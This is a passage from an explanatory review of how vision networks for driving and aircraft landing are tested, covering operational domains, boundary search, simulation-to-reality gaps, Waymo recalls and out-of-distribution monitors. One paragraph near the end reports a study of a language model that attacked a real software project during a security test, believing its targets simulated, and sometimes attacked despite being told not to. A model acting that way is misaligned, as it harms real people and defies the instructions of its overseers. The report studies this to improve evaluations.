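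This is odd, because Ducoffe and colleagues had defined the same cone, with the same six ranges, and had set out to generate images inside it. Neither team gives a cause, but the sampling method is a likely one. To place the aircraft, Ducoffe and colleagues started at the centre of each range and added Gaussian noise, which means random amounts that follow a bell curve. A bell curve has no hard limits, so some values land outside the range. An image has to be within all six ranges at once, so small losses multiply. If each value independently had a 93% chance of being in range, the share of images inside the cone would be

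$$0.93^6 \approx 0.65$$

Bougacha and colleagues describe a second possible cause. Rolling an aircraft and then pitching it also changes its yaw relative to the runway, so three permitted rotations can combine to produce an angle outside the permitted range. They also found that map sources and flight simulators can place the same runway a few metres apart, so an aircraft just inside the cone in one source was sometimes just outside it in another. These differences can't explain the 64%, because the synthetic images in the original dataset all came from Google Earth Studio. But a real aircraft also estimates its position from imperfect sensors and maps, so it may be outside the cone when its instruments show it inside, or the reverse.

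Bell-curve sampling would also explain why training data is thin inside the cone. A value with a 93% chance of being in range has its limits about 1.8 standard deviations from the centre, where images are a fifth as common as at the centre. Where two values are both at their limits, images are a twenty-fifth as common. Training would therefore have included the fewest images of the permitted positions closest to the edge.

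Dario and colleagues removed the 4,344 images outside the cone so that the training data would match the domain. That is reasonable, but it also removes examples from just beyond the limit, where an aircraft may briefly fly. *LARD 2.0* tests whether such examples help. Bougacha and colleagues sampled positions evenly across each range instead of concentrating them in the middle. They also defined a band around the domain, the "Extended ODD", for runways where at least one value is out of range but none is beyond twice its limit.

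They then trained two copies of YOLOv8, a standard object detector, one to detect only runways inside the domain and the other to detect those in the band as well. The test images showed 53,610 runways inside the domain and 8,178 in the band, all at airports absent from the training data. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a detector finds more runways, makes fewer false detections and draws more accurate boxes.

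| | Trained on the domain only | Trained on the domain and the band |
|---|---|---|
| Band runways detected | 4,632 (57%) | 7,808 (95%) |
| Score if detections in the band count as errors | 0.697 | 0.627 |
| Score if correct detections in the band earn credit | 0.688 | 0.698 |

Bougacha and colleagues conclude that training on the band slightly reduces precision inside the domain, but the table's last row suggests that much of the apparent loss comes from the scoring. Busy airports often have several runways, so one image can show a runway inside the domain next to one in the band. A detector that finds both loses points under the stricter score, even if it finds the runway inside the domain perfectly.

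The 57% figure is also ambiguous. The first copy had learned to treat runways in the band as background, so missing them was what it had been trained to do. Its developers could describe the 4,632 detections as useful generalisation or as failures to ignore the wrong runway. Someone has to decide which behaviour the aircraft needs just outside the domain before a test there can be passed or failed.

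### Searching for the frontier of behaviours

A test generator can look for the point at which a network stops working, instead of collecting failures wherever they turn up. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, introduced DeepJanus for this purpose. They define the frontier of behaviours as a set of pairs of very similar inputs, where the system handles one input in each pair correctly and fails on the other. They looked for such pairs with a digit classifier and with a network that steers a simulated car. The search works as follows:

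1. DeepJanus takes a seed that the system handles correctly, makes two copies and slightly alters one of them, for instance by moving a point on the outline of a digit or on the centre line of a road.
2. It runs the system on both copies and scores each result. For a digit, the score is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. For a road, it is half the width of the lane minus the car's distance from the middle of the lane. A positive score means success and a negative one means failure.
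3. It multiplies the two scores. If one copy scores 0.07 and the other −0.05, the product is negative, so the pair straddles the frontier.
4. It favours pairs whose members are close together and which differ from the pairs it has already saved. Then it alters the best candidates again and repeats the process, for 4,000 rounds with digits and 100 with roads.

The second preference keeps the search from finding one weak spot and returning to it forever.

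The significance of a failure depends on where it falls relative to the limit of the operational domain. Riccio and Tonella judged roads by American highway design guidelines, which set a minimum curve radius of 47 feet for a road designed for 15 miles an hour. This minimum works like a limit of the operational domain. If the car leaves its lane on a curve with a 60-foot radius, it has failed on a road it should handle, and the developers have a defect to fix. If it first fails at 46 feet, it barely meets the requirement. If it first fails at 30 feet, it can handle much tighter curves than it should ever encounter.

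The researchers compared a weak steering network, trained on one winding road, with a stronger one also trained on 30 varied roads. DeepJanus found 229 roads on which the weak network let the car leave its lane, and 56 of them met the guidelines. It found 142 such roads for the strong network, but only one met the guidelines, with a tightest curve of 47.4 feet. The tightest curves on the other 141 averaged about 37 feet, a fifth tighter than the guidelines allow.

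The average of 10 feet overstates the strong network's margin, because a margin depends on the nearest failure. The network failed on one road at 47.4 feet, so it had no margin for at least one shape of road. The result also covers only curves, because every drive took place on a clear day, on an empty road and at low speed. A network with a wide margin on tight bends could still fail in light fog.

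The digit results are less favourable to the better network. Riccio and Tonella tested one classifier with 99.1% accuracy on ordinary test images and another with 84.3%. For each classifier, they showed people 90 failures, with one person judging each. People recognised the correct digit in 82 of the weak classifier's failures and 69 of the strong one's. Both classifiers therefore failed the researchers' own standard, which requires a system's frontier to lie outside the set of valid inputs. The strong classifier's failures were harder to read, though. On a scale from −2 to 2, people's average confidence in the digits they recognised was 0.5 for the strong classifier and 1.5 for the weak one.

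Riccio and Tonella also summarise each frontier by its radius, the average distance from an easy reference input such as a straight road. The radius is a poor measure of margin. The strong classifier's radius was less than 3% larger than the weak one's, although the weak classifier made about 17 times as many errors on ordinary digits. For roads, the difference between the radii of the failing inputs was not statistically significant by the researchers' threshold. The curve limit in feet is more useful, because an engineer can compare it with a real road.

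### Boundaries between classes

Later tools look for a different kind of boundary. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) starts from how testers treat ordinary software. For a function that adds two whole numbers, a tester would try the lowest and highest permitted values, their immediate neighbours and one ordinary value. That gives five values for each number and 25 combinations. Images have no such extremes, so the paper's tool, Mimicry, uses the classifier's uncertainty. It blends features of the classifier's second-ranked class into the image until the top two classes have nearly equal probabilities.

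Mimicry does the blending with a generative model, so it doesn't need the hand-built model of the scene that DeepJanus needs. Weißl and colleagues found that, across five sets of images, Mimicry got closer to the boundary than DeepJanus or Sinvad did, and human assessors accepted more of its images as valid.

The boundary between two classes is not the edge of the operational domain. Even a perfect classifier has to change its answer somewhere between a 5 and a 6, so a change isn't always a fault.

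*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, which builds on Mimicry, tested an alternative to filtering out doubtful images near such boundaries. The method usually discarded a starting image if the classifier was wrong or unsure about it, but one version tried to rescue these images by moving them toward a typical picture. With digits, this version needed 161 starting images to produce 15 failures that people accepted as valid, and 12 of the 15 came from rescued images. Without any such adjustment, 504 starting images produced 11 valid failures. In one case, people could not recognise the original picture, although the classifier gave the intended answer. After the adjustment, people could recognise the digit, but the classifier got it wrong. A team that discards doubtful images at the start may therefore lose some of its best sources of real failures.

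### Using a failure outside the domain to measure a margin

Suppose a carmaker approves a car for roads where a driver can see at least 100 metres. One network starts to miss stationary vehicles when visibility falls to 95 metres, and another at 40. Both meet the requirement, so a team that discards every failure outside the domain would rate them equally.

Suppose the car's visibility sensor can read 10 metres too high, and visibility can fall by another 20 metres in the five or six seconds the car needs to stop. The car may then still be moving when visibility is down to 70 metres, where the second network can detect a stationary vehicle but the first can't. The failure at 95 metres breaks no rule about the network, but it is important evidence because it shows that the car has no safe way of leaving its domain.

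The car has different jobs on either side of 100 metres. Above 100 metres, it has to drive normally, read signs and follow a route. Between 100 and 70 metres, it only has to come to a safe stop, which requires it to detect obstacles and stay in its lane but not to read every sign. The 70-metre limit doesn't need a margin of its own as long as the estimates of sensor error and stopping time are sound, because the car will have stopped by then.

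Measuring a margin this way requires a scale. Testers can render fog at 95, 80 and 70 metres and see where the network fails, but a tool such as Sinvad offers no such scale. The runway experiment has a milder form of this problem because its band includes aircraft that are out of range in any of six ways. The 57% detection rate therefore doesn't show whether the detector is weak on roll, distance or something else.

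### Waymo's floods and closed freeways

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had problems of this kind on real roads in 2026. It described them in the safety defect reports it must file with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

On 20 April an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. TTNews (2026), a transport news outlet, reported that this happened in San Antonio and that Waymo temporarily suspended its service there. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

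The car detected the floodwater well enough to react, but it slowed down when it needed to stop. The network might have passed a test that only measured whether it could detect floodwater. Finding this fault requires testing the whole car, as in the DeepJanus experiment's simulated drives, where a road counted as a failure only if the car left its lane.

Waymo's first remedy shows part of its operational domain, which the recall report doesn't describe in full. On the day of the event, Waymo changed the "approved scope of operation" to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road, so cars had been allowed to drive in at least some of those conditions until then. Waymo enforced the new limits through weather-related controls and map changes, and was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May. Narrowing the domain was much faster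 than repairing the software, and it immediately lowered the chance that a car would meet another flood. But the new limits depend on predicting where water will collect, so a car could still meet an unpredicted flood.

Waymo's cars also had early trouble with freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes one event in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs they failed to recognise and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction.

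Freeway driving was inside the approved domain, but the report doesn't specify whether construction zones were. A crew can also close a freeway within minutes by putting out cones, while the description of the domain stays the same.

The Phoenix events were at least partly failures of perception, because the cars didn't recognise the signs. Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first would be a failure of planning. The remedy also suggests that the fallback was weak, since the new software slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, and Waymo made it easier for remote staff to help a car that has entered one.

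Neither recall report mentions training data or unfamiliar inputs, and Waymo left the cause field blank in both. The reports therefore give no basis for counting these events as out-of-distribution failures. The cars may have missed the Phoenix signs because such signs were rare in the training data, but they may equally have missed them for some other reason, despite plenty of examples.

Waymo stopped or restricted freeway driving after each group of events, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had again entered closed freeway lanes. A second recall covered cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

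## Whether failures on generated inputs recur in real use

Unlike Waymo's failures, which happened on real roads, a test generator's failures happen on a computer, usually on one altered image at a time. For such a failure to recur in real use, a natural change must affect the network as the artificial one did, the wrong output must lead to a wrong action, and a real vehicle must fail where the simulated one did. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately.

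### From artificial changes to natural ones

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. For the synthetic conditions, they altered ImageNet photographs with 38 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated fog, or with tiny pixel changes designed to cause an error (adversarial changes). For the natural conditions, they used unaltered photographs from other collections, including ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, a reproduction of the ImageNet test set with new photographs.

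A network that does well on ordinary photographs usually does well on unfamiliar ones too, so Taori and colleagues removed this effect. They fitted a curve, $\beta$, that gives the accuracy to expect on the new images from a network with a given accuracy on ordinary ones. The effective robustness of a network $f$ is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

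Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on ordinary photographs and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new images. For example, if networks that score 80% on ordinary photographs typically score 70% on the new images, a network that scores 80% and 73% has an effective robustness of three percentage points.

Effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and for adversarial changes the correlation was −0.05. Resistance to corruptions therefore accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how networks did on ImageNetV2 relative to what their ordinary accuracy predicted. A developer who chose a network because it coped well with artificial noise and blur would have learned very little about how it would do on ImageNetV2 beyond what its ordinary accuracy already indicated.

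This gives the false-alarm view only limited support. The 0.24 figure comes from an average over many corruptions, and some, such as changes in brightness, were better predictors than others. ImageNetV2 is also a new collection of ordinary photographs, not foggy or blurred ones, so a network's trouble with artificial fog could predict trouble with real fog without affecting its ImageNetV2 score. The correlation is also across whole networks, so it can't show whether any particular failure has a natural counterpart.

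Robustness to some artificial changes did predict robustness to natural ones. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes were more consistent than expected across neighbouring video frames, by 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. But this training also lowered their general accuracy. On the difficult frames, adversarially trained ResNet50 networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet50 on the first set and 0.7 points less accurate on the second. Results were better on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. One adversarially trained network did 22.7 points better than expected on it and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

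All these networks date from 2020 or earlier, and most were trained only on ImageNet. Newer networks are often trained on large collections of web images. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that the older tests measure change relative to ImageNet, so an image that was unfamiliar to a 2020 network may be familiar to a newer one. It introduces harsher artificial distortions to challenge the newer models. A team that tests a newer network on an old set of corrupted images may therefore not be testing it on unfamiliar inputs.

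Recent evidence still gives little reason to treat a score on corrupted images as a substitute for a score on images with natural changes. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares vision transformers, a type of image network, trained in different ways. Three trained to imitate another network scored about 71% on a standard set of corrupted photographs. One trained from scratch scored 72.2%, and one adapted from an existing network 75.5%. The order was different on natural changes. The comparison includes only one network of each of the last two kinds, so another training run might change the order. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) treats corruptions and natural changes as complementary measures of robustness and tests on both.

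The gap between tests and real use is much smaller when ordinary equipment makes the same changes as the test. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, studied six large models from OpenAI and Meta that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They applied nine kinds of common edit, including JPEG compression and changes of brightness and contrast. The models were generally not robust to these edits, and the programs that used their output became less accurate. The researchers could predict how much performance would drop from their robustness scores for the models.

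A camera that saves a picture as a JPEG compresses it just as a tester would, so a failure on compressed images can recur almost exactly. Artificial snow imitates real conditions less closely, because a program may paint white flecks over a stop sign, but real snow also sticks to the sign, hides the lane markings and changes how other drivers behave. Engineers have more reason to expect a failure to recur when they can name the physical process that would cause it and show that the test reproduces that process.

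### From a wrong output to a wrong action

A network that steers a car outputs a new angle many times a second, and each angle changes the camera's next images. Offline testing runs the network on recorded images without letting it control a vehicle. In online testing, the network drives a real or simulated vehicle.

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared offline and online testing for three publicly available steering networks. They generated 90 simulated scenarios with different roads, traffic and weather. The real footage supplied for testing the networks showed only sunny weather, so the snowy and rainy scenarios were probably unlike the networks' training data.

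A network failed offline if its steering angle differed from the correct one by an average of 2.5 degrees or more. It failed online if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane. Across the three networks, the 270 results were:

| | Passed online | Failed online |
|---|---|---|
| Passed offline | 44 | 150 |
| Failed offline | 2 | 74 |

The offline test missed 150 of the 224 online failures, or about two-thirds. When it did find a failure, the car also failed online in 74 of 76 cases. But the cars failed in 83% of all drives, so an offline failure raised the chance of an online one only from 83% to 97%. This is weaker support for taking offline failures seriously than it may seem from the 74 cases alone. Haq and colleagues think the car passed in the other two cases only because the road was short.

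Small errors can accumulate, which explains some of the missed failures. To choose their thresholds, the researchers estimated how far a car drifts if it travels at speed $v$ for a time $t$ in a direction that is wrong by an angle $\theta$. The calculation amounts to

$$d = v\,t\,\sin\theta$$

At 30 km/h, an error of 2.5 degrees moves the car about a metre sideways in 2.7 seconds, and an error of 1 degree moves it 1.5 metres in about ten seconds. In one of the simulated drives, the network's error was below 1 degree on every image in the offline test, but the car went more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane.

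Errors can also cancel. If a network steers 1 degree too far left for a second and then 1 degree too far right for a second, this formula puts the car back on its original line. The offline test cannot distinguish the two situations because it averages the size of the errors and ignores their direction:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_i\right|$$

Here $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the network's angle for image $i$ and $\theta_i$ is the correct angle. The average error is 1 degree whether the car weaves harmlessly or drifts steadily into the next lane.

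Haq and colleagues looked for rules, based on features such as road shape and weather, to identify when an offline test could replace an online one, since offline testing takes fewer resources. No rule predicted agreement between the tests with more than 71% accuracy. For one network, the two tests disagreed in about 95% of the scenarios with curved roads.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) suspected in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* that the method had exaggerated the disagreement. A car can steer well for most of a drive and then leave the road in the last few seconds, which barely affects the average error. The correct steering angles also came from an autopilot that had followed a different path and so seen different images.

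They repeated the comparison on a radio-controlled car and a simulated copy of it, using two of the same network designs. For each network in each setting, they used 18 drives that failed because of added corruptions and 18 normal drives without corruptions. They examined only the last three seconds before the car left the road in each failed drive. They took the correct angle for each image from the most similar image in the training set.

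| | Failed drives that the offline test caught | Normal drives that it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 34 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Physical car | 34 of 36 | 9 of 36 |

With averaging over whole drives in simulation, the method Haq and colleagues had used, the offline test missed more than half of the failures. The averaging therefore probably caused much of the earlier disagreement.

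The replication shows that wrong outputs usually precede a crash, but it doesn't show that they usually cause one. Testers can identify the last three seconds before a failure only after the failure has happened. A tester with a thousand misread images from a generator has no such sequence to examine, and so can't tell which errors would have built up and which the car would have corrected.

Of the nine wrongly flagged drives, Stocco and colleagues looked closely at those from one network and found that it often just drove differently from the person whose steering angles were used as the correct answers. After one bend, the person corrected the car's course while the network steered nearly straight ahead. At another point, the network began turning left a few frames before the person did. The car stayed on the track both times. These were normal drives on a familiar track, so treating one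 driver's steering as the only correct answer can cause false alarms even when the inputs are familiar.

Offline tests can closely match online ones if their inputs come from complete drives. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded the messages exchanged inside a driving system during simulated drives and used them to test the planning module, which chooses the vehicle's path, by itself. These tests detected the same 658 collisions as the full drives and cut the time to reproduce them by 44% to 78%. The recordings preserve what led up to each collision, unlike an isolated image from a test generator. Because the method tests only the planner, it doesn't show how often a misread image would cause a collision.

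### From the simulator to the road

Most online tests take place in a simulator because crashing real cars is expensive and dangerous. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, describe two ways a simulator can mislead. It can produce false alarms, which are failures that do not recur in reality, or it can create false confidence by being easier than reality, so that real failures never appear in the test.

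In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) ran the same tests on a one-sixteenth-scale car and on its simulated copy. They tested three steering networks under image corruptions and adversarial changes, in 642 runs. Corruptions caused more failures, and more severe ones, on the physical car than in the simulator. Adversarial changes, however, fooled the networks much more easily in the simulator, and the resulting failures did not correspond to those on the physical car. In their 2023 paper, Stocco and colleagues put the overall transfer between the two settings at 60%.

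Many adversarial failures in simulation did not recur on the physical car, but dismissing the failures under blur and noise would have been a serious mistake. Simulated passes could not all be trusted either, because the physical car failed more often under corruptions than its simulated copy did.

In the earlier study, the networks' steering angles in the simulator and on the real track were statistically indistinguishable, but the paths of the two cars differed. This fits the earlier point about accumulation, since a difference too small to detect in a single angle can still change a car's path over several seconds. The researchers could also halve the number of physical tests by checking where a network was uncertain in simulation.

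Both studies used a toy-sized car at low speed, on a closed track without traffic. They also used a neural network to estimate the physical car's position from its camera images, so errors in that estimate may explain some of the difference between the settings. More importantly for this dispute, software added the fog and blur to the images even when the car was real. The results therefore show how artificial fog affects a physical car, but don't establish how real fog would affect it.

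Haq and colleagues compared real and simulated images without a physical car, matching 92 simulated sequences to stretches of real driving footage. For two of their networks, the average steering error on the simulated and real images differed by no more than 2.5 degrees in about 96% of the pairs. For the third, this was true of only 66%, and in all the remaining pairs the error was larger on the simulated images. They concluded that simulated images were a reliable substitute for real ones, which is reasonable for the first two networks. But a developer testing the third would have to investigate many failures that the real footage didn't produce.

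In their 2023 replication, Stocco and colleagues criticise this comparison because Haq and colleagues matched the sequences by steering angle, so the paired images could look quite different. For their own comparison, they used a network that translates real images into simulated-looking ones, which gave them closely matched pairs. The difference in error was then negligible for 55% to 84% of sequences, depending on the driving network and whether it had been trained on real or simulated images. Better matching made the simulator look more trustworthy, but non-negligible differences remained in a substantial minority of sequences.

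Image translation can also make the tests themselves more realistic. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, wanted to test a network that labels every pixel in images of European streets, but their simulator drew American suburbs. They trained a second network to turn the simulator's map of roads, cars and buildings into a picture of a European street. Retraining on the failures they found this way raised the tested network's accuracy by eight percentage points, more than retraining on images from competing methods.

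The improvement suggests that at least some of the failures came from real weaknesses. But Attaoui and colleagues trained the translating network on the same dataset as the network they were testing, so the translated pictures probably share that dataset's gaps. Simulators also have gaps, since they offer only some of the conditions in an operational domain. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2025) uses image generators to add others.

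Making a simulator look more realistic doesn't necessarily make its test results more accurate. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a better image can leave a car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing difference can change the result of a test in which the car barely stops in time. Of the 235 studies they reviewed on the gap between simulation and reality, 107 compared sensor data or perception, 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported how often the system passed its tests or had to give up control. A developer can therefore learn much more from this research about whether a simulated camera image resembles a real one than about whether a simulated failure would also happen on the road.

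Lambertenghi and colleagues call for paired tests that report all four combinations of passing and failing in simulation and reality. They also want separate results for routine scenes and for scenes close to the limit of acceptable behaviour. This would be especially useful at the edge of an operational domain, where a small error in the simulator could change whether the system passes.

People who test language models similarly dispute whether misbehaviour in an artificial test predicts misbehaviour in real use. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model called Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while describing the people it targeted as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a closed simulation to see whether that belief explained the attack. Even after they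 added 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the test, the model attacked in every replay. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model states that it is in a simulation. Because the replays were also simulated, they can't show how often the model would attack in ordinary use. Anthropic, which developed the model, also discusses the difficulty of building tests that predict real-world behaviour.

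### The missing study

The driving and image experiments mostly suggest that failures under adversarial changes are false alarms in everyday use, although an attacker could still cause them deliberately. There is stronger evidence that failures under blur, noise and similar corruptions expose real weaknesses, because the physical car did worse than the simulated one. None of the experiments measured how often the tested conditions occur in use, so they offer little help to engineers who want to judge failures by exposure and harm.

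None of these studies looked in records of real use for the failures that a validity filter had discarded. A carmaker could do so by saving every discarded failure and a record of how the generator made it. After the cars had been on the road for a while, people would label a sample of their camera images, including any that the runtime monitor had rejected. The carmaker could then compare the network's error rate on images that resemble a discarded failure with its error rate on the rest.

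Suppose that 200 of a million road images resemble discarded failures, and the network gets 40 of those 200 wrong. If it gets 0.1% of the other images wrong, errors are 200 times as common on the 200 images, so the filter removed evidence of a real weakness. But those 40 errors are only about 4% of the roughly 1,040 total, so the carmaker would still need to know how much harm they could do before deciding what to fix first. If the error rate on the 200 images were also 0.1%, discarding the failures would have made very little difference.

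Finding no matching images would favour the false-alarm view, but it wouldn't prove that such images never occur. With no matches in a million independently sampled images, the true frequency could still be as high as about three in a million at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a large fleet recording many images a second would encounter such images quite often.

The hardest part would be deciding which road images count as similar. Measuring similarity with an autoencoder trained on the carmaker's own data would bring back the errors that make validity filters unreliable. Matching images by recorded conditions, such as heavy snow and a partly covered sign, would avoid those errors, but it would work only for generators that record these conditions.

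A carmaker may already have made this comparison privately, and Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that published research may underrepresent what companies do.

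## Whether runtime detection catches the inputs that testing set aside

Without a study of whether discarded failures recur on the road, a team that discards them needs protection in case they do. A runtime monitor could provide this, but only if it reliably rejects the kinds of input that the filter discarded.

### How a detector scores an input

An OOD detector gives each input a score and compares it with a threshold. A simple and common score is the network's confidence, its highest softmax value. Developers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) describe two ImageNet classifiers for which this rule put the threshold at 38% confidence, so the detector would accept an image that the network labels with only 40% confidence. The rule does not limit how many unfamiliar images the detector accepts.

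Dario and colleagues built a detector for their runway experiment that looks only at the image and ignores the network. It works as follows:

1. It measures four properties of every training image: brightness, saturation (how vivid the colours are), entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges.
2. It fits a curve to the values of each property, showing how common each value is.
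3. It marks the most extreme values of each property as abnormal, for example the lowest and highest 1%.
4. In use, it measures the same four properties of each new image and rejects the image if any of them is abnormal.

Suppose 98% of the training images have a brightness between 0.3 and 0.7. The detector will then reject an image with a brightness of 0.8, even if the runway is clearly visible.

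The detector rejects an image if any of four properties falls in the lowest or highest 1% of training values, so it should reject at most 8% of images like those in the training set. It rejected about 19% of the ordinary test images. Some of the test images showed the runway from positions outside the operational domain, but the published figures imply a rejection rate of about 18% even for positions inside it. The training images came from 22 runways and the test images from 79 others, so the range of normal values was probably too narrow for new airports.

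The best threshold also depends on what the system will encounter. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 monitors against nine threats, including blur, new classes of object and adversarial changes. The monitors worked best when the researchers tuned the threshold on familiar images plus examples of the threat being tested. Adding examples of many other threats brought no overall benefit. When the threat was unknown, tuning on familiar images alone worked better. A large collection of discarded test failures may therefore be a poor basis for setting a threshold unless the failures resemble what the system will encounter.

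### What a perfect detector would miss

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* examines how much protection an OOD detector could provide at best. The researchers paired each of three familiar image sets with nine unfamiliar ones and tested two networks on every pair, which made 54 scenarios. A third of the unfamiliar sets showed new classes of object, a third had changes such as blur or extra brightness, and a third had adversarial changes. The researchers knew which set each image came from, so they could simulate a perfect detector that rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one.

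The perfect detector rejects every image of a new class, and the network is wrong on all of these images. But in the 18 scenarios with new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors, because networks also make mistakes on familiar images, which the detector accepts. For example, a network that gets 8% of familiar images wrong will make 800 errors on 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 errors on 10,000 images of new classes. The perfect detector catches only the 10,000 errors on new classes, or 92.6% of the total.

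An equal mix like this can make the detector look much more useful than it is in practice. If one image in 100 shows a new class, the same network makes 8,920 errors on 100,000 images, and the perfect detector catches 1,000 of them, or 11%. At the same mix, if the network gets 0.1% of familiar images wrong, the detector catches 91% of the errors. An OOD detector is therefore most valuable for a network that rarely fails on familiar inputs.

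The perfect detector caught an even smaller share of errors in the scenarios with altered images and adversarial changes. It also rejected many images that the networks had classified correctly. When the researchers doubled the brightness of small photographs of animals and vehicles, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. If these brighter images count as out-of-distribution, a perfect detector rejects all of them, including the roughly four-fifths that the network classifies correctly. The definition of out-of-distribution doesn't settle whether they count.

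These results show that even a perfect OOD detector isn't enough to make a system safe. They don't refute the false-alarm view, because its defenders already expect developers to fix failures on familiar inputs.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors in series. The first, an operational domain monitor, uses the aircraft's position and attitude to check that it is inside the landing cone. The second, the OOD monitor, measures the four image properties. The third, an error monitor, checks for signs that the network has made a mistake. During training, it records values from inside the network whenever the network detects a runway correctly, and draws boxes around groups of these values. In use, it rejects a detection whose values fall outside every box.

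To measure the results, they adapted three quantities from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. For a test set of $n$ images, the adapted versions are

$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs rejected}}{n}$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs accepted}}{n}$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \frac{\text{correct outputs rejected}}{n}$$

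The safety gain and the residual hazard always add up to the network's error rate. An output counted as wrong if the network missed the runway or drew a box that didn't match it closely enough. The standard for a match was strict, so some errors were imprecise boxes around the right runway.

The table gives the results for 2,212 ordinary test images. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the network's error rate on the images the monitors rejected.

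| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate on rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | None rejected |
| Operational domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Error | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

Together, the monitors cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105, but they needlessly rejected 31.1% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because the combined safety gain is close to the sum of the separate gains.

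The results in the last column are less favourable. The network was wrong on about 20% of all images, so it would also be wrong on about 20% of images rejected at random. The operational domain monitor and the OOD monitor did barely better than random rejection. All three monitors together rejected about 41% of the images and caught 48% of the errors, whereas rejecting the same share at random would have caught about 41%. The network was still wrong on about 18% of the images that all three accepted.

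This is a harsh test of the operational domain monitor, which is meant to enforce the stated conditions, not to predict errors. The OOD monitor is also deliberately simple. But the result shows why a large safety gain means little unless we also know how many inputs the monitor rejected to achieve it.

The simplified measures also ignore any danger the rejections cause. In the original definition by Guerin and colleagues, the safety gain can be negative, because a monitored system can be less safe than an unmonitored one. For example, if a rejection makes an aircraft abandon its landing close to the ground, a full assessment would have to include the risk of that manoeuvre.

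### Inputs far from the training data and close to it

Dario and colleagues then altered the same 2,212 images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. These are some of the results for the OOD monitor alone.

| Alteration | Error rate without a monitor | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.202 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19% |
| Light Gaussian noise | 0.319 | 0.000 | 0.679 | Almost 100% |
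| Heavy Gaussian noise | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 100% |
| Light fog | 0.242 | 0.153 | 0.311 | 40% |
| Heavy fog | 0.293 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 95% |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 19% |
| Heavy frosted blur | 0.407 | 0.124 | 0.433 | 72% |

The monitor caught every error on images with Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel. On images with medium frosted blur, which look as if taken through frosted glass, it missed about 85% of the errors (a residual hazard of 0.327 out of 0.386). The blur nearly doubled the network's error rate but barely changed how often the monitor rejected images, from 19.1% of the clean ones to 19.4% of the blurred ones. The blur probably had so little effect on the monitor because it scrambles nearby pixels without greatly changing an image's overall brightness or colour.

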